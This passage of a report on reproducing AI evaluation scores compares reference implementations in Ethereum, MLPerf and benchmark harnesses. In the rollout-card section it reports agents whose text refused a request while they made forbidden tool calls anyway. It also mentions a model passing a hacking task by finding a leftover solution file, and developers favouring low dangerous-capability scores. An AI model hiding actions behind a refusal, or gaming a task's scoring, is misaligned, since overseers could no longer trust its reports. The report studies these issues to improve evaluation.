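In the second step, the author has predicted only one number, and EELS supplies the rest of the final state, including the sender's balance after paying for gas, Ethereum's charge for computation. If EELS miscalculated the gas, slot 0 would still contain 3, and the wrong balance would go into the fixture as the required answer. The Ethereum Foundation's *Filling Tests* warns that a fixture can be created successfully and still be wrong, and it mentions gas calculations as one place where errors can go unnoticed.

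With several clients, such an error would probably not last long. Clients that calculated gas correctly would all fail the test, and if five separate teams all got the same balance, different from the one EELS gave, the maintainers would have good reason to suspect EELS. Bitcoin's developers got this kind of comparison only when version 0.8 changed the database, and by then the program was in use on the live network.

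EELS comes closest to the second of the three roles, a source of expected outputs. The Ethereum Foundation calls it a "source of truth" but also calls any deviation from Ethereum's intended behaviour a bug, so in principle the program can be wrong. A reference scorer for AI evaluations could have the same status, and laboratories would test their own scorers against its published verdicts. If several laboratories' scorers disagreed with the reference in the same way, the reference's maintainers would have to use the written scoring rules to defend their verdict, or change it. They could also keep complete copies of old versions so that a regulator could recompute a score under the rules that applied when a model came out.

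### Independent programs that fail together

Both Ethereum's clients and the IETF's rule depend on separate programmers rarely making the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a strong form of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran each program on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a separate reference implementation, which they called the gold version.

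Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. For instance, the specification told them to compare angles using numbers of limited precision, and several compared the cosines of the angles instead. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had shown this mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For two programs that separate teams write in the same way, the probability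 that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They will actually fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

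The experiment started a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had pioneered a method in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the answer. He and his colleagues objected that the students had not fully followed the method and that the acceptance tests were too weak. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures are independent and had never claimed that voting was useless.

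Their data support this distinction. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. In an average group of three programs, at least two failed together on about 37, so a majority vote would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. If failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together on only about one input, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than thirty. Littlewood and Miller added in 1989 that teams using deliberately different methods may find different inputs difficult, in which case two programs can fail together less often than independence predicts.

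### What agreement between harnesses proves

For the two-implementation rule, pairs of programs matter more than groups of three. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. Since each program failed on about 700 on average, comparing it with a second program would have exposed about 98% of its failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking one implementation against another exposes errors, and that their agreement doesn't prove them correct. These rates come from students' programs for one small problem, so they are no guide to the error rates of AI evaluators.

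If two separately written scorers give different verdicts on the same stored transcript, at least one has a mistake or the scoring rules are unclear. Evaluators can learn this without deciding in advance which scorer is right. If the scorers agree on many varied transcripts, the rules are probably clear enough for strangers to follow in those cases.

Agreement between implementations doesn't show that the rules measure the right thing. In the invented web server task, suppose the written rule counts any submission of the correct string as a success. Two teams could implement this rule faithfully, and both scorers would pass a model that found the string in the forgotten folder and never attacked the login page. A third faithful implementation would pass it too. Someone would have to read the transcript to see that the rule was bad.

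Agreement also means less if the evaluators share code. Two laboratories that take a benchmark from Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made AI tests, have in effect run one implementation twice. A report that two laboratories obtained the same score should therefore include the genealogy that Dusseault and Sparks asked for: who wrote the task set, the scaffold and the scorer, and which parts the laboratories share. Even if the laboratories have separate staff, their harnesses could easily contain the same mistakes if the same AI model wrote both.

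## MLPerf, a reference for results that vary by chance

An Opus decoder or an Ethereum client should always give the same output for the same input, so testers can compare two of them directly. But an engineer who trains the same neural network twice on the same machine may need noticeably more data the second time. Each test in MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine-learning hardware, has a reference implementation. To allow for chance variation, MLPerf uses a statistical check on whether a company's result is consistent with the reference. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs MLPerf and also publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots.

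### Closed and open entries

MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a network to a set quality. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained network. The reference programs for training are slow. In their repository, MLCommons calls them starting points of "alpha" or "beta" quality and warns against using them for real performance measurements. Companies rewrite them for their own hardware and submit the results. If the code conflicts with the written rules, the written rules take precedence. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* calls the rules "the official source of truth".

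Companies can enter a closed or an open division. The closed division compares hardware and software on equal terms. According to Dell, a server maker that submits results, a closed training entry must keep the reference's data preprocessing, model, training method and quality target. Entrants can write their own code in any software framework but can change only a few training settings. For the Llama 3.1 8B test, MLCommons lets them change only the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment), the learning rate (which controls the size of the adjustments) and the length of the warm-up period at the start. In the open division, entrants may use a different model or training method.

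The inference suite has the same two divisions. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) requires closed entries to use a model, preprocessing and postprocessing equivalent to the reference's, and open entries to document how they deviate. Every inference entry must use a program called LoadGen, which runs the benchmark, writes the log files and can check whether anyone has modified its source code. Entrants are free to reimplement everything that LoadGen measures.

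### Catching an entry that learns too quickly

Training time is the number of examples a network needs multiplied by the time the system takes to process each one. MLPerf is meant to compare systems on the time per example. An entrant could also reduce the number of examples needed, either by quietly changing the mathematics of training or by luck. Mattson (2020) lists two sources of luck: the random numbers with which training starts, and rounding that differs from run to run.

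The entrants can't all use identical settings either, because larger systems need larger batches. The network needs more examples when batches are larger. In the Llama 3.1 8B test, the reference needs an average of about 162,000 examples at a batch size of 16 and about 346,000 at 128.

MLCommons therefore publishes reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference needs at several batch sizes. MLCommons' *Contributing*, its guide for people who write references, sets out most of the procedure:

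1. The reference's developers choose the target quality. They train the network many times and plot quality against training length. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, and they pick a target just after the bend. On the flat part, a tiny difference in quality corresponds to a large difference in training length, so the results would vary too much.
2. They choose N, the number of runs that each entrant must submit. It is 10 for most tests. The Llama 3.1 405B test requires only three, because each run is very expensive, while a medical imaging test with a small dataset and erratic results once required 40.
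3. They run the reference at least 2N times at each of at least three batch sizes, with a different random seed each time. For N = 10, this means 60 runs or more.
4. For each batch size, they calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the training length. The standard deviation divided by the mean is the coefficient of variation, which allows them to compare the noise in different tests.
5. A program called the RCP checker compares each entrant's training length with the reference's.

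The checker only looks for entries that are too fast. As Dell explains, the reference sets a lower bound on how little training a valid entry can need. A one-sided t-test is the textbook way to ask whether one average is lower than another by more than chance would explain, and it illustrates how such a bound works:

t = (m_R − m_E) / (s × √(1/n_R + 1/n_E))

Here m_R and m_E are the average training lengths of the reference and the entry, n_R and n_E are their numbers of runs, and s is the standard deviation of a single run, assumed to be the same for both. A large t means the entry learned suspiciously quickly.

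For Llama 3.1 8B at a batch size of 64, the published mean is 226,714 examples and the standard deviation is 10,900. If the reference's developers made 20 runs and an entrant made 10, the denominator is about 4,220 examples. At the conventional 5% level, an entry fails if t is above 1.70, which means an average below about 219,500 examples. An entrant that averages 222,000 has a t of 1.1 and passes, while one that averages 215,000 has a t of 2.8 and fails. An honest entrant would get an average that low only about once in 200 attempts.

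The entrant that passed still gets no advantage from its luck, because MLCommons normalizes results that needed less training than the reference. A time of 100 minutes would become about 102. MLCommons also discards each entrant's fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. Even so, it estimates that published results are uncertain by very roughly 2.5% for imaging tests and 5% for the others.

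The margin depends on the noise and the number of runs. In the example, an entry can be about 3% faster than the reference before the test rejects it. Single runs of the Llama 3.1 405B test vary less, but the same calculation gives a margin of about 4% there, with three runs of the entry and six of the reference.

### Reducing the noise

The margin can become too wide to be useful, so MLCommons also tries to reduce the variation. When its engineers built a test around the model GPT-OSS 20B, the coefficient of variation was at first about 15%. With 10 runs of the entry and 20 of the reference, a t-test would have allowed the entry to learn almost 10% faster than the reference. The engineers reduced the coefficient to less than 5%, which would lower the margin to about 3% (MLCommons, 2026).

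Part of the noise came from the measurement. Before each check, the program had been reshuffling the validation data, the examples used to measure the network's quality, so the data changed between checks. The engineers made every check use the same 1,024 examples. They also changed a setting that had let some runs go off course by chance, and standardised how the initial random weights are drawn.

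The coefficient is 1.5% for another new test, based on DeepSeek-V3. MLCommons (2026) has all entrants start from the same partly trained network, because the early phase of training is unstable and would have taken about half the test. It also sets a minimum batch size and a formula for the learning rate.

The checker has also had bugs. Before using the reference points, it should discard any that lie above a straight line between their neighbours, since the reference probably trained badly at those batch sizes. A bug report in the MLCommons repository points out that after discarding a point, the checker failed to recheck the one before it. Suppose the reference needs 100,000, 128,000, 160,000 and 150,000 examples at four evenly spaced batch sizes. The checker keeps the second point and discards the third. It should then discard the second as well, because the line from the first point to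 the fourth passes through about 117,000 at that batch size, but the checker keeps it. An honest entrant that needs 117,000 examples then appears to learn suspiciously fast. According to the report, such errors led to unfair rejections and adjustments. Its author could identify the bug because the original specification described the correct method.

### Accuracy targets for inference

A company can make a trained network run faster by storing its numbers with fewer digits, but the network may then give worse answers. A closed inference entry must therefore reach a set fraction f of the reference's accuracy:

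accuracy of entry ≥ f × accuracy of reference

For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons set f at 99% of the accuracy the model has with 16-bit numbers. Some other tests have a stricter version at 99.9%. If the reference answers 80% of questions correctly, an entry needs 79.2% under the looser rule and 79.92% under the stricter one.

The inference round of early 2026 added a test with a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, and MLCommons (2026) gives its targets directly as scores. An entry must get at least 82.92% on the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2024, with eight attempts at each. It also needs at least 74.95% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with five attempts at each, and 84.68% on the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench, with three. The engineers ran the evaluation several times to find reliable thresholds.

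These repeats are necessary because the noise can exceed the allowed drop in score. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so eight attempts at each make 240, and the target amounts to 199 correct answers. If every attempt had an independent 83% chance of success, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, while a 99% rule allows a drop of only about 0.8 points. The actual noise is smaller because some problems are easy for the model and others nearly impossible. But the 99% rule is fixed regardless of the noise, whereas the training check bases its margin on measured variation.

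The GPT-OSS test measures accuracy on hard problems and speed on routine summaries, so an entrant might use an accurate set-up for the problems and a faster, less accurate one for the summaries. Two further checks guard against this. One tests accuracy on the science questions while the system runs in its speed configuration. The other requires the summaries' average length to be within 10% of the reference's. If the reference averages 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), an entry must average between 1,125 and 1,375.

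MLPerf's tests for phones use another kind of acceptance band. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), auditors install the company's app on a phone restored to factory settings and repeat the measurements. The company's result is accepted if the auditors' measurements are within 5% of it.

### Competitors as reviewers

MLCommons' working groups decide which tests to add and remove, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. A task force then builds each new test. Under the 2024 version of MLCommons' general rules, an advisory board must also approve the proposal, and the groups should seek opinions from people who don't submit results. The reference code for a training test must be complete 16 weeks before the submission date, after which the developers can only fix bugs. The reference convergence points are due 12 weeks before submission. Bug fixes stop four weeks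 before submission, when the code becomes final.

After submission, each entrant must review the code of at least one other entry. To object, an entrant must cite the offending lines, the rule they break and, if relevant, the lines of the reference they fail to match. A review committee tries to settle the objection by what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitting companies vote, with one vote each. The committee's chairs and MLCommons' officers vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing to, a random number generator breaks it.

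Companies may vote on objections to their own entries, because the rules rely on competitors' interests to balance one another. A two-thirds majority of submitters can depart from the rules or exclude an entry that conflicts with MLPerf's purpose of producing fair and useful results. The committee's deliberations are confidential. Its decisions set no precedent, so a lasting change has to be written into the rules. Any MLCommons member can still object after the results are public. If a group of at least four chairs finds the objection worth pursuing, it appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest.

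MLCommons retires references when they no longer resemble current practice. Training BERT, a language model from 2018, was one of the tests from 2020 until MLCommons replaced BERT with Llama 3.1 8B. The data and any starting checkpoints must stay available until MLCommons retires a test and for a year after its last use. A regulator who rechecks old capability scores might need them for longer.

### An acceptance band for capability scores

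The maintainers of a reference harness for dangerous capabilities could publish a distribution of scores in the same way. On the invented set of forty hacking tasks, a model with a 0.3 chance of success at each task would score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from one pass to the next. If the maintainers made 20 passes with the reference harness and a laboratory made 10 with its own, a laboratory average below about 25% would be too low to attribute to chance by the same t-test. The laboratory would then have to look for the cause in the components of its harness.

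In this example, the test flags scores that are too low. MLPerf checks for results that are too good because its entrants want to be fast, whereas an AI developer may prefer a low score. If a score is above the band, the evaluator should read the transcripts in case the model found a forgotten solution file, but should keep the successes if they are genuine. Adjusting results that beat the reference, as MLPerf does, would be harmful here because it would erase evidence of what the model can do.

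The maintainers would also have to fix the number of passes, as MLPerf does. Otherwise, a laboratory could hide a weak set-up by testing less. With only one pass, the lower limit would fall to about 17%, and solving seven of the forty tasks would be enough to meet it.

MLPerf's check on output length would be easy to adapt as well. If a laboratory's agent typically stops after 50 commands and the reference agent continues for 300 on the same model, the laboratory may have set its limit too low. But a better scaffold might also finish sooner, so the difference alone would justify an investigation but not a rejection.

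MLPerf's methods for reducing noise need more caution. Using the same tasks in every run, as MLCommons did with its validation examples, is harmless. But choosing tasks because their results are stable could remove those that a model solves only once in twenty attempts, and a government may need to know about even that success rate if the attack is severe.

### Measuring the machine or the model

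The main difficulty is that MLPerf uses a fixed model to measure machines, while a capability test measures the model itself. MLCommons can compute its reference points weeks before the entries arrive because it knows which network everyone will train. A new AI model has no reference distribution until someone runs the reference harness on it, and before release only the developer and any outside testers it admits can do that. They would have to pay for the reference runs as well as their own, and a developer that did both sets of runs would be supplying the standard for its own result.

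The maintainers could instead publish score distributions for older models that anyone can run. This reference model approach would catch a broken sandbox or a scorer that rejects correct answers, but it would not show that the laboratory's scaffold suits the new model. If a scaffold cuts off long reasoning, an older model might still get its expected score while a newer one that reasons for much longer is held back.

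The GPT-OSS accuracy test comes closest to a capability test, because it scores a model's answers to hard questions. But MLCommons already knows roughly how well GPT-OSS should do, and uses the questions to check whether a company's system has made the model's answers worse. MLCommons therefore treats a low score as a fault in the system, whereas a new model's low score on a hacking test may only mean that the model lacks the skill.

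MLPerf's two divisions suggest a partial answer. A laboratory could report a closed result, using the reference scaffold and settings, and an open result, using its best methods. It would also describe how those methods differ from the reference. The closed result would allow comparisons between laboratories, and the open one would show how much the score rises with better elicitation. A safety threshold should apply to the higher of the two, because both are lower bounds on what the model can do.

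MLPerf's voting system would be harder to adopt for dangerous-capability tests. It works because hardware companies compete on their scores. If one company's false result goes undetected, its rivals lose sales, so they have a reason to read its code closely. AI developers also compete, and one might well object if a rival used a weak test to clear a dangerous model. But a lenient scoring rule would make release easier for all of them, and if only developers could vote, none would have a commercial reason to oppose it.

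## One benchmark run through several evaluation packages

Companies that enter MLPerf start from a published reference program. A benchmark for language models may also come with a program, but evaluators usually write their own version as part of a package that runs many benchmarks. In 2023, one model scored about 64%, 64% and 49% on three versions of the same benchmark.

### Three programs for MMLU

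MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it in a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Readers noticed that the top model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, a package from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the code published by MMLU's creators at Berkeley. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through HELM, a package from Stanford. Four of the results, in percent, were:

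| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B came third under the first two programs and first under the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B did little better than guessing under the first two programs but scored higher under the harness, so the harness was not simply stricter.

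The prompts differed only slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator can turn these probabilities into an answer in several ways.

One MMLU question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer, A, is that protein transporters called GLUT4 carry it in, and answer B is that it enters only when insulin is present. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to "Glucose" as its next token, 25% to "A", 20% to "B", and less to everything else.

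- The Berkeley code compares only the four letters. "A" has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the most probable token of all. This is "Glucose", so the model gets nothing.
- The harness compared complete answers, each with its letter and its text. Suppose the model would follow "A" with the exact text of answer A with a probability of 0.001, because GLUT4 is a rare name, and would follow "B" with the text of answer B with a probability of 0.01. Answer A then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025, and answer B has 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. The program chooses B, which is wrong.
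- An evaluator can also divide the logarithm of each probability by the answer's length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If answer A has 12 tokens and answer B has 8, the results are ln(0.00025)/12 = −0.69 and ln(0.002)/8 = −0.78. The program now chooses A.

The model's output is the same in all four cases, and two of the methods mark it correct.

The Berkeley code and HELM gave LLaMA-65B almost identical scores. All three programs put five worked examples before each question, which makes the model unlikely to produce a stray word such as "Glucose". Most of the 15-point gap therefore probably arose because the harness compares complete answers.

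Hugging Face considered whether one method was best. The method with the highest average score would bring out the most ability, but it compares only the four answer letters, which rules out every other answer and may help weak models too much. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would face the same difficulty, because they have good reason to prefer the highest score anyone has obtained, but only if the successes are genuine. A model can pick the right letter out of four by chance.

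The harness's developers then changed their code to match the Berkeley program. This made the Berkeley program the reference implementation in practice, although nobody had shown that comparing letters measured knowledge better.

### The same settings in three packages

Current packages can disagree by even more. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings: no worked examples, no randomness in the model's choice of words, 300 questions and the same random seed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias.

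| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.460 | 0.617 | 0.677 |
| BBQ | not included | 0.910 | 0.683 |

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the benchmark's full answers. HELM joins the options to the question and ranks the resulting texts. Inspect shows the model lettered options, compares the probabilities of the letters, and looks up the correct letter in a separate table. As in 2023, the lowest score came from comparing complete answers and the highest from comparing single letters.

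Li and colleagues present these figures as an illustration and warn against treating them as a measurement of the packages themselves. The packages score different things, and each adds its own text around the question. Separating these causes would require editing the task definitions in all three. The packages also drew their 300 questions separately, so the questions may not match, but chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain much of the gap. If each package drew at random from the same pool, the difference between the lowest and highest TruthfulQA scores would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the actual difference is almost 22.

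A laboratory could therefore report the model, benchmark, temperature and number of examples it used, and a second laboratory could follow these settings correctly and still get a score that differs by 22 points. To reproduce the score, the second laboratory would also need to know which package and version the first had used.

### How often two evaluators would disagree

The main experiment in *SafetyRepro* used a single harness, which Li and colleagues wrote themselves. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks and varied the settings that an evaluator has to choose. Four prompt templates, three levels of randomness and three numbers of worked examples gave 36 configurations in which the model writes out its answer. Another 12 compared probabilities instead, where randomness plays no part, so most of the benchmarks had 48 configurations.

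Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14% to 69% across the 48 configurations. Switching only between written answers and probabilities changed the score by as much as 47 points. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, the three models ranked in all six possible orders, depending on the configuration.

To show what this means for a pass mark, Li and colleagues calculate how often two different configurations give opposite verdicts on the same model. Let n be the number of configurations and p the fraction in which the model passes. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of configurations, and in np × n(1 − p) of them one passes and the other fails, so

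flip rate = 2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, the model Mistral-7B passed in 24 configurations and failed in 24. These 48 configurations form 1,128 pairs, and the results differ in 24 × 24 = 576 of them, a flip rate of 51.1%. Two evaluators who chose different configurations at random would therefore disagree slightly more often than not about whether the model passed.

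An even split gives the highest flip rate possible with 48 configurations. If the model had failed in only one, the rate would have been 4.2%. The rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. Mistral-7B's scores ranged from 37% to 69.5%, so with a pass mark of 70% it failed every time and the flip rate was zero. Li and colleagues chose their example pass marks after seeing the results, and real evaluators do not choose configurations at random. The even-split rate shows how bad the disagreement can be when the pass mark falls in the middle of a model's range.

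The whole experiment has other limits. Li and colleagues used small models, compressed to fit on consumer hardware. In a side test with less compression, the median score changed by 1.7 points, but one score changed by almost 21. None of the benchmarks tested agents or dangerous capabilities.

Their harness also had bugs. A review of an earlier version found eight. The worst bug affected prompts longer than 2,048 tokens. The harness cut off the end of these prompts, so the model saw the worked examples but not the question. It still produced a score each time. Fixing the bugs changed one score by 51 points.

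If a standards body had adopted the earlier version as a reference harness, a laboratory that showed its models the whole question would have appeared to deviate from the standard.

### Runs that end without an answer

An agent's run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The sandbox may crash, the model's server may time out, or a language model grader may return a verdict that the program can't read. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined how 50 public repositories of evaluation and training code handle such failures. They found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score.

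Each repository received a severity rating, and one received two because it treats two kinds of test differently. In 11 of the 51 cases, the program counts serious failures in the score without reporting them. In 31, it drops failures without showing how many. In the other nine, it records them somewhere, but not beside the score.

FastChat, the code behind a chatbot test called MT-Bench, scores an answer −1 if it cannot read the grader's verdict, then removes every −1 before computing the average. Another tool, promptfoo, gives such an answer zero and counts it as a failure, which lowers the score.

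On the invented set of forty hacking tasks, suppose a model solves 18 and fails 16, and the sandbox crashes during the other six. If crashes count as failures, the score is 18/40, or 45%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 18/34, or 53%. Under a policy that requires extra safeguards at 50%, the model would need them by the second rule but not the first. A reader who sees only the score could not tell which rule the evaluator used.

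Masters and colleagues also collected 37 discrepancies between reporting rules: 22 in success rates, nine in costs or token counts, and six in timing. This evidence is weaker than a total of 37 might make it seem, because only five compare different treatments of exactly the same output or model call. Thirteen compare separate runs or reports on the same model and task, including the old MMLU case. In another twelve, two programs use the same name for different measures. The remaining seven are contrasts within a single harness.

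Their experiment gives clearer evidence, because they kept saved outputs fixed and changed only the rule that turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | What changed | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | How the test code runs | 0.6 |
| GPQA, science questions | How the scorer extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Whether missing repairs count as failures | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
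| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or an AI grader | 4.2 |
| τ-bench, tasks with tools | Checking the final database or the agent's calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

The largest shift, on MLE-Bench, is also the least surprising, because the two definitions of a pass describe different achievements. Of the saved entries, 34.2% passed when a pass meant finishing above the median, and 13.3% passed when it meant winning a gold medal.

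The τ-bench result is more troubling because both scoring rules are reasonable, and switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The web server task could have the same problem if one scorer checked only the submitted string and another also checked the recorded commands.

A reference scorer could remove these differences, and the table suggests that it would help most in tests of agents. Scores for short answers already differed by only about a point between programs, but scoring long sequences of actions requires more decisions about what to count.

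### Where different set-ups agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, agree well with the results of independent runs. They agree even though four widely used evaluation programs word the prompt differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI also varied the prompt and temperature using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated a single set-up.

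In a wider comparison of frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' GPQA scores were close to its own, so systematic exaggeration seemed rare. Among the exceptions was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond and Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not easily identify them, because reports often omit the prompt and temperature.

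These findings are compatible with *SafetyRepro*. A recent reasoning model works through a question in writing and then gives a letter in the requested format, so scorers have little room to disagree about its answer. In Li and colleagues' package comparison, the programs instead inferred the answer from probabilities. Epoch AI also notes that prompts mattered more for earlier models.

Model size alone doesn't remove the problem, however. Li and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with models of 32 and 34 billion parameters. The spread between configurations almost disappeared on three benchmarks, but it grew on TruthfulQA and BBQ. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the spread rose from 49 to 63 points.

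If a dangerous-capability test consists of multiple-choice virology questions, for example, evaluators may already agree well enough on a recent model's score without a reference harness. Tests of agents give them more to disagree about, including the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one programming benchmark under two scaffolds.

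### The connection to the model

Two laboratories with identical harnesses can still get different scores if they access the model in different ways. Many evaluators send prompts over the internet to a provider instead of running the model themselves, and for an open model they can often choose among several providers.

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs for each. It retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. Scores differed between providers for every model, and Epoch AI found a range of causes:

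- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- Some returned empty or incomplete answers.
- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test, and several providers' limits were too low for it.
- An intermediary failed to pass on the requested level of reasoning to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

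Providers also served newer models worse than established ones, and evaluators are usually in a hurry to test the newer ones.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference in τ-bench scores between its own programming interface and the standard one that most providers offer. Evaluators can avoid providers by running a model on their own machines, but they still have to choose the software that loads it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) points out that such software can differ in how it formats a conversation, splits text into tokens and chooses the next token.

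Most of these faults lower the score, so on a dangerous-capability test they would make a model look safer than it is. A reference harness would not prevent this, because its code stops at the request to the provider. The harness's maintainers would also have to specify the connection to the provider, or require evaluators to report every failed request.

According to Epoch AI, evaluators try to reproduce a model's known scores through a provider before they trust that provider with new tests, so the known model serves as a reference. This check would have missed the fault with Amazon's service if the reference model had no setting for its level of reasoning. Epoch AI suggests that the developer's own service could be the standard of comparison, but evaluators with secret questions may be reluctant to send them to the developer.

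### Standard records instead of standard code

Some researchers propose letting everyone keep their own harness but standardising what they publish about each run. Masters and colleagues propose a package of files called a rollout card, where a rollout is the record of one attempt at a task. The card contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, any failures, and the rules used to produce each score. It also lists what each score left out. Anyone with the card can score the same run using a different rule.

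Researchers can use old records to answer questions that the records' makers had not considered. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 responses from a safety test that had labelled the written answers safe. In 1,002 of them, about 21%, the agent had made a forbidden tool call, and in almost all of these it had refused the request in its text. A published score for safe answers would have hidden these calls, but the researchers found them without running the models again.

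*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter format for results from any source. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. It can also include the individual answers. Converters translate the output of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format, and a public database covers more than 22,000 models.

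Sometimes a good record removes a disagreement completely. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on one text, one program gave 5.47 and another 8.79. Both had the same total error, but the first divided it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words:

perplexity = e^(total error / number of units)

A reader who knows the unit and both counts can convert one figure into the other, but MMLU scores can't be converted this way. If a record contains only the letter the model wrote, nobody can work out which complete answer the harness would have selected, because that depends on probabilities the evaluator did not save.

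Batzner and colleagues also used their format to check official HELM results. They reran three older models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones answer by answer. On one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order from which HELM picked them. On another, the official answers of a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. Comparing only final scores would have shown a gap without revealing either cause. The format doesn't always reveal the cause, though, especially if the original record omits how the evaluator ran the model.

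Such gaps are common. The database's entries come from 31 reporting formats, which on average give the temperature in only 23% of cases. For 98% of results, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records to avoid losing old results, and mark what is missing. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* acknowledges that the format's usefulness will depend on how many people adopt it, and that companies can still withhold their settings.

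Accounts of the LLaMA-65B case disagree about which code produced the score of 63.7, a small example of what goes wrong without records. Masters and colleagues attribute the score to the Berkeley code, while Batzner and colleagues attribute it to HELM. Hugging Face's article supports both attributions, because its table gives 63.7 for HELM and 63.6 for the Berkeley code, but its text gives 63.7 for the Berkeley code.

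For dangerous-capability tests, complete records would be most useful together with a reference scorer. An outside reviewer could run the scorer on a laboratory's saved transcripts, which would expose leniency or faults in the laboratory's own scorer without any new runs. This would not expose a weak scaffold. It also would not stop a laboratory from publishing only the runs that suited it, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. Their format lets a publisher remove sensitive parts or restrict access. Evaluators would often need to do this with a transcript of a successful attack, but then outsiders could not check the score themselves.

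Records also don't settle which score counts. Every Eval Ever keeps both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU results, each with the name of its harness, and its maintainers "do not arbitrate" between valid runs. Researchers can work with both scores, but if a law applied to models that score above 60%, a regulator would need a single score, because one record would put LLaMA-65B above the threshold and the other below it.

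## Government institutes test the same model and compare results

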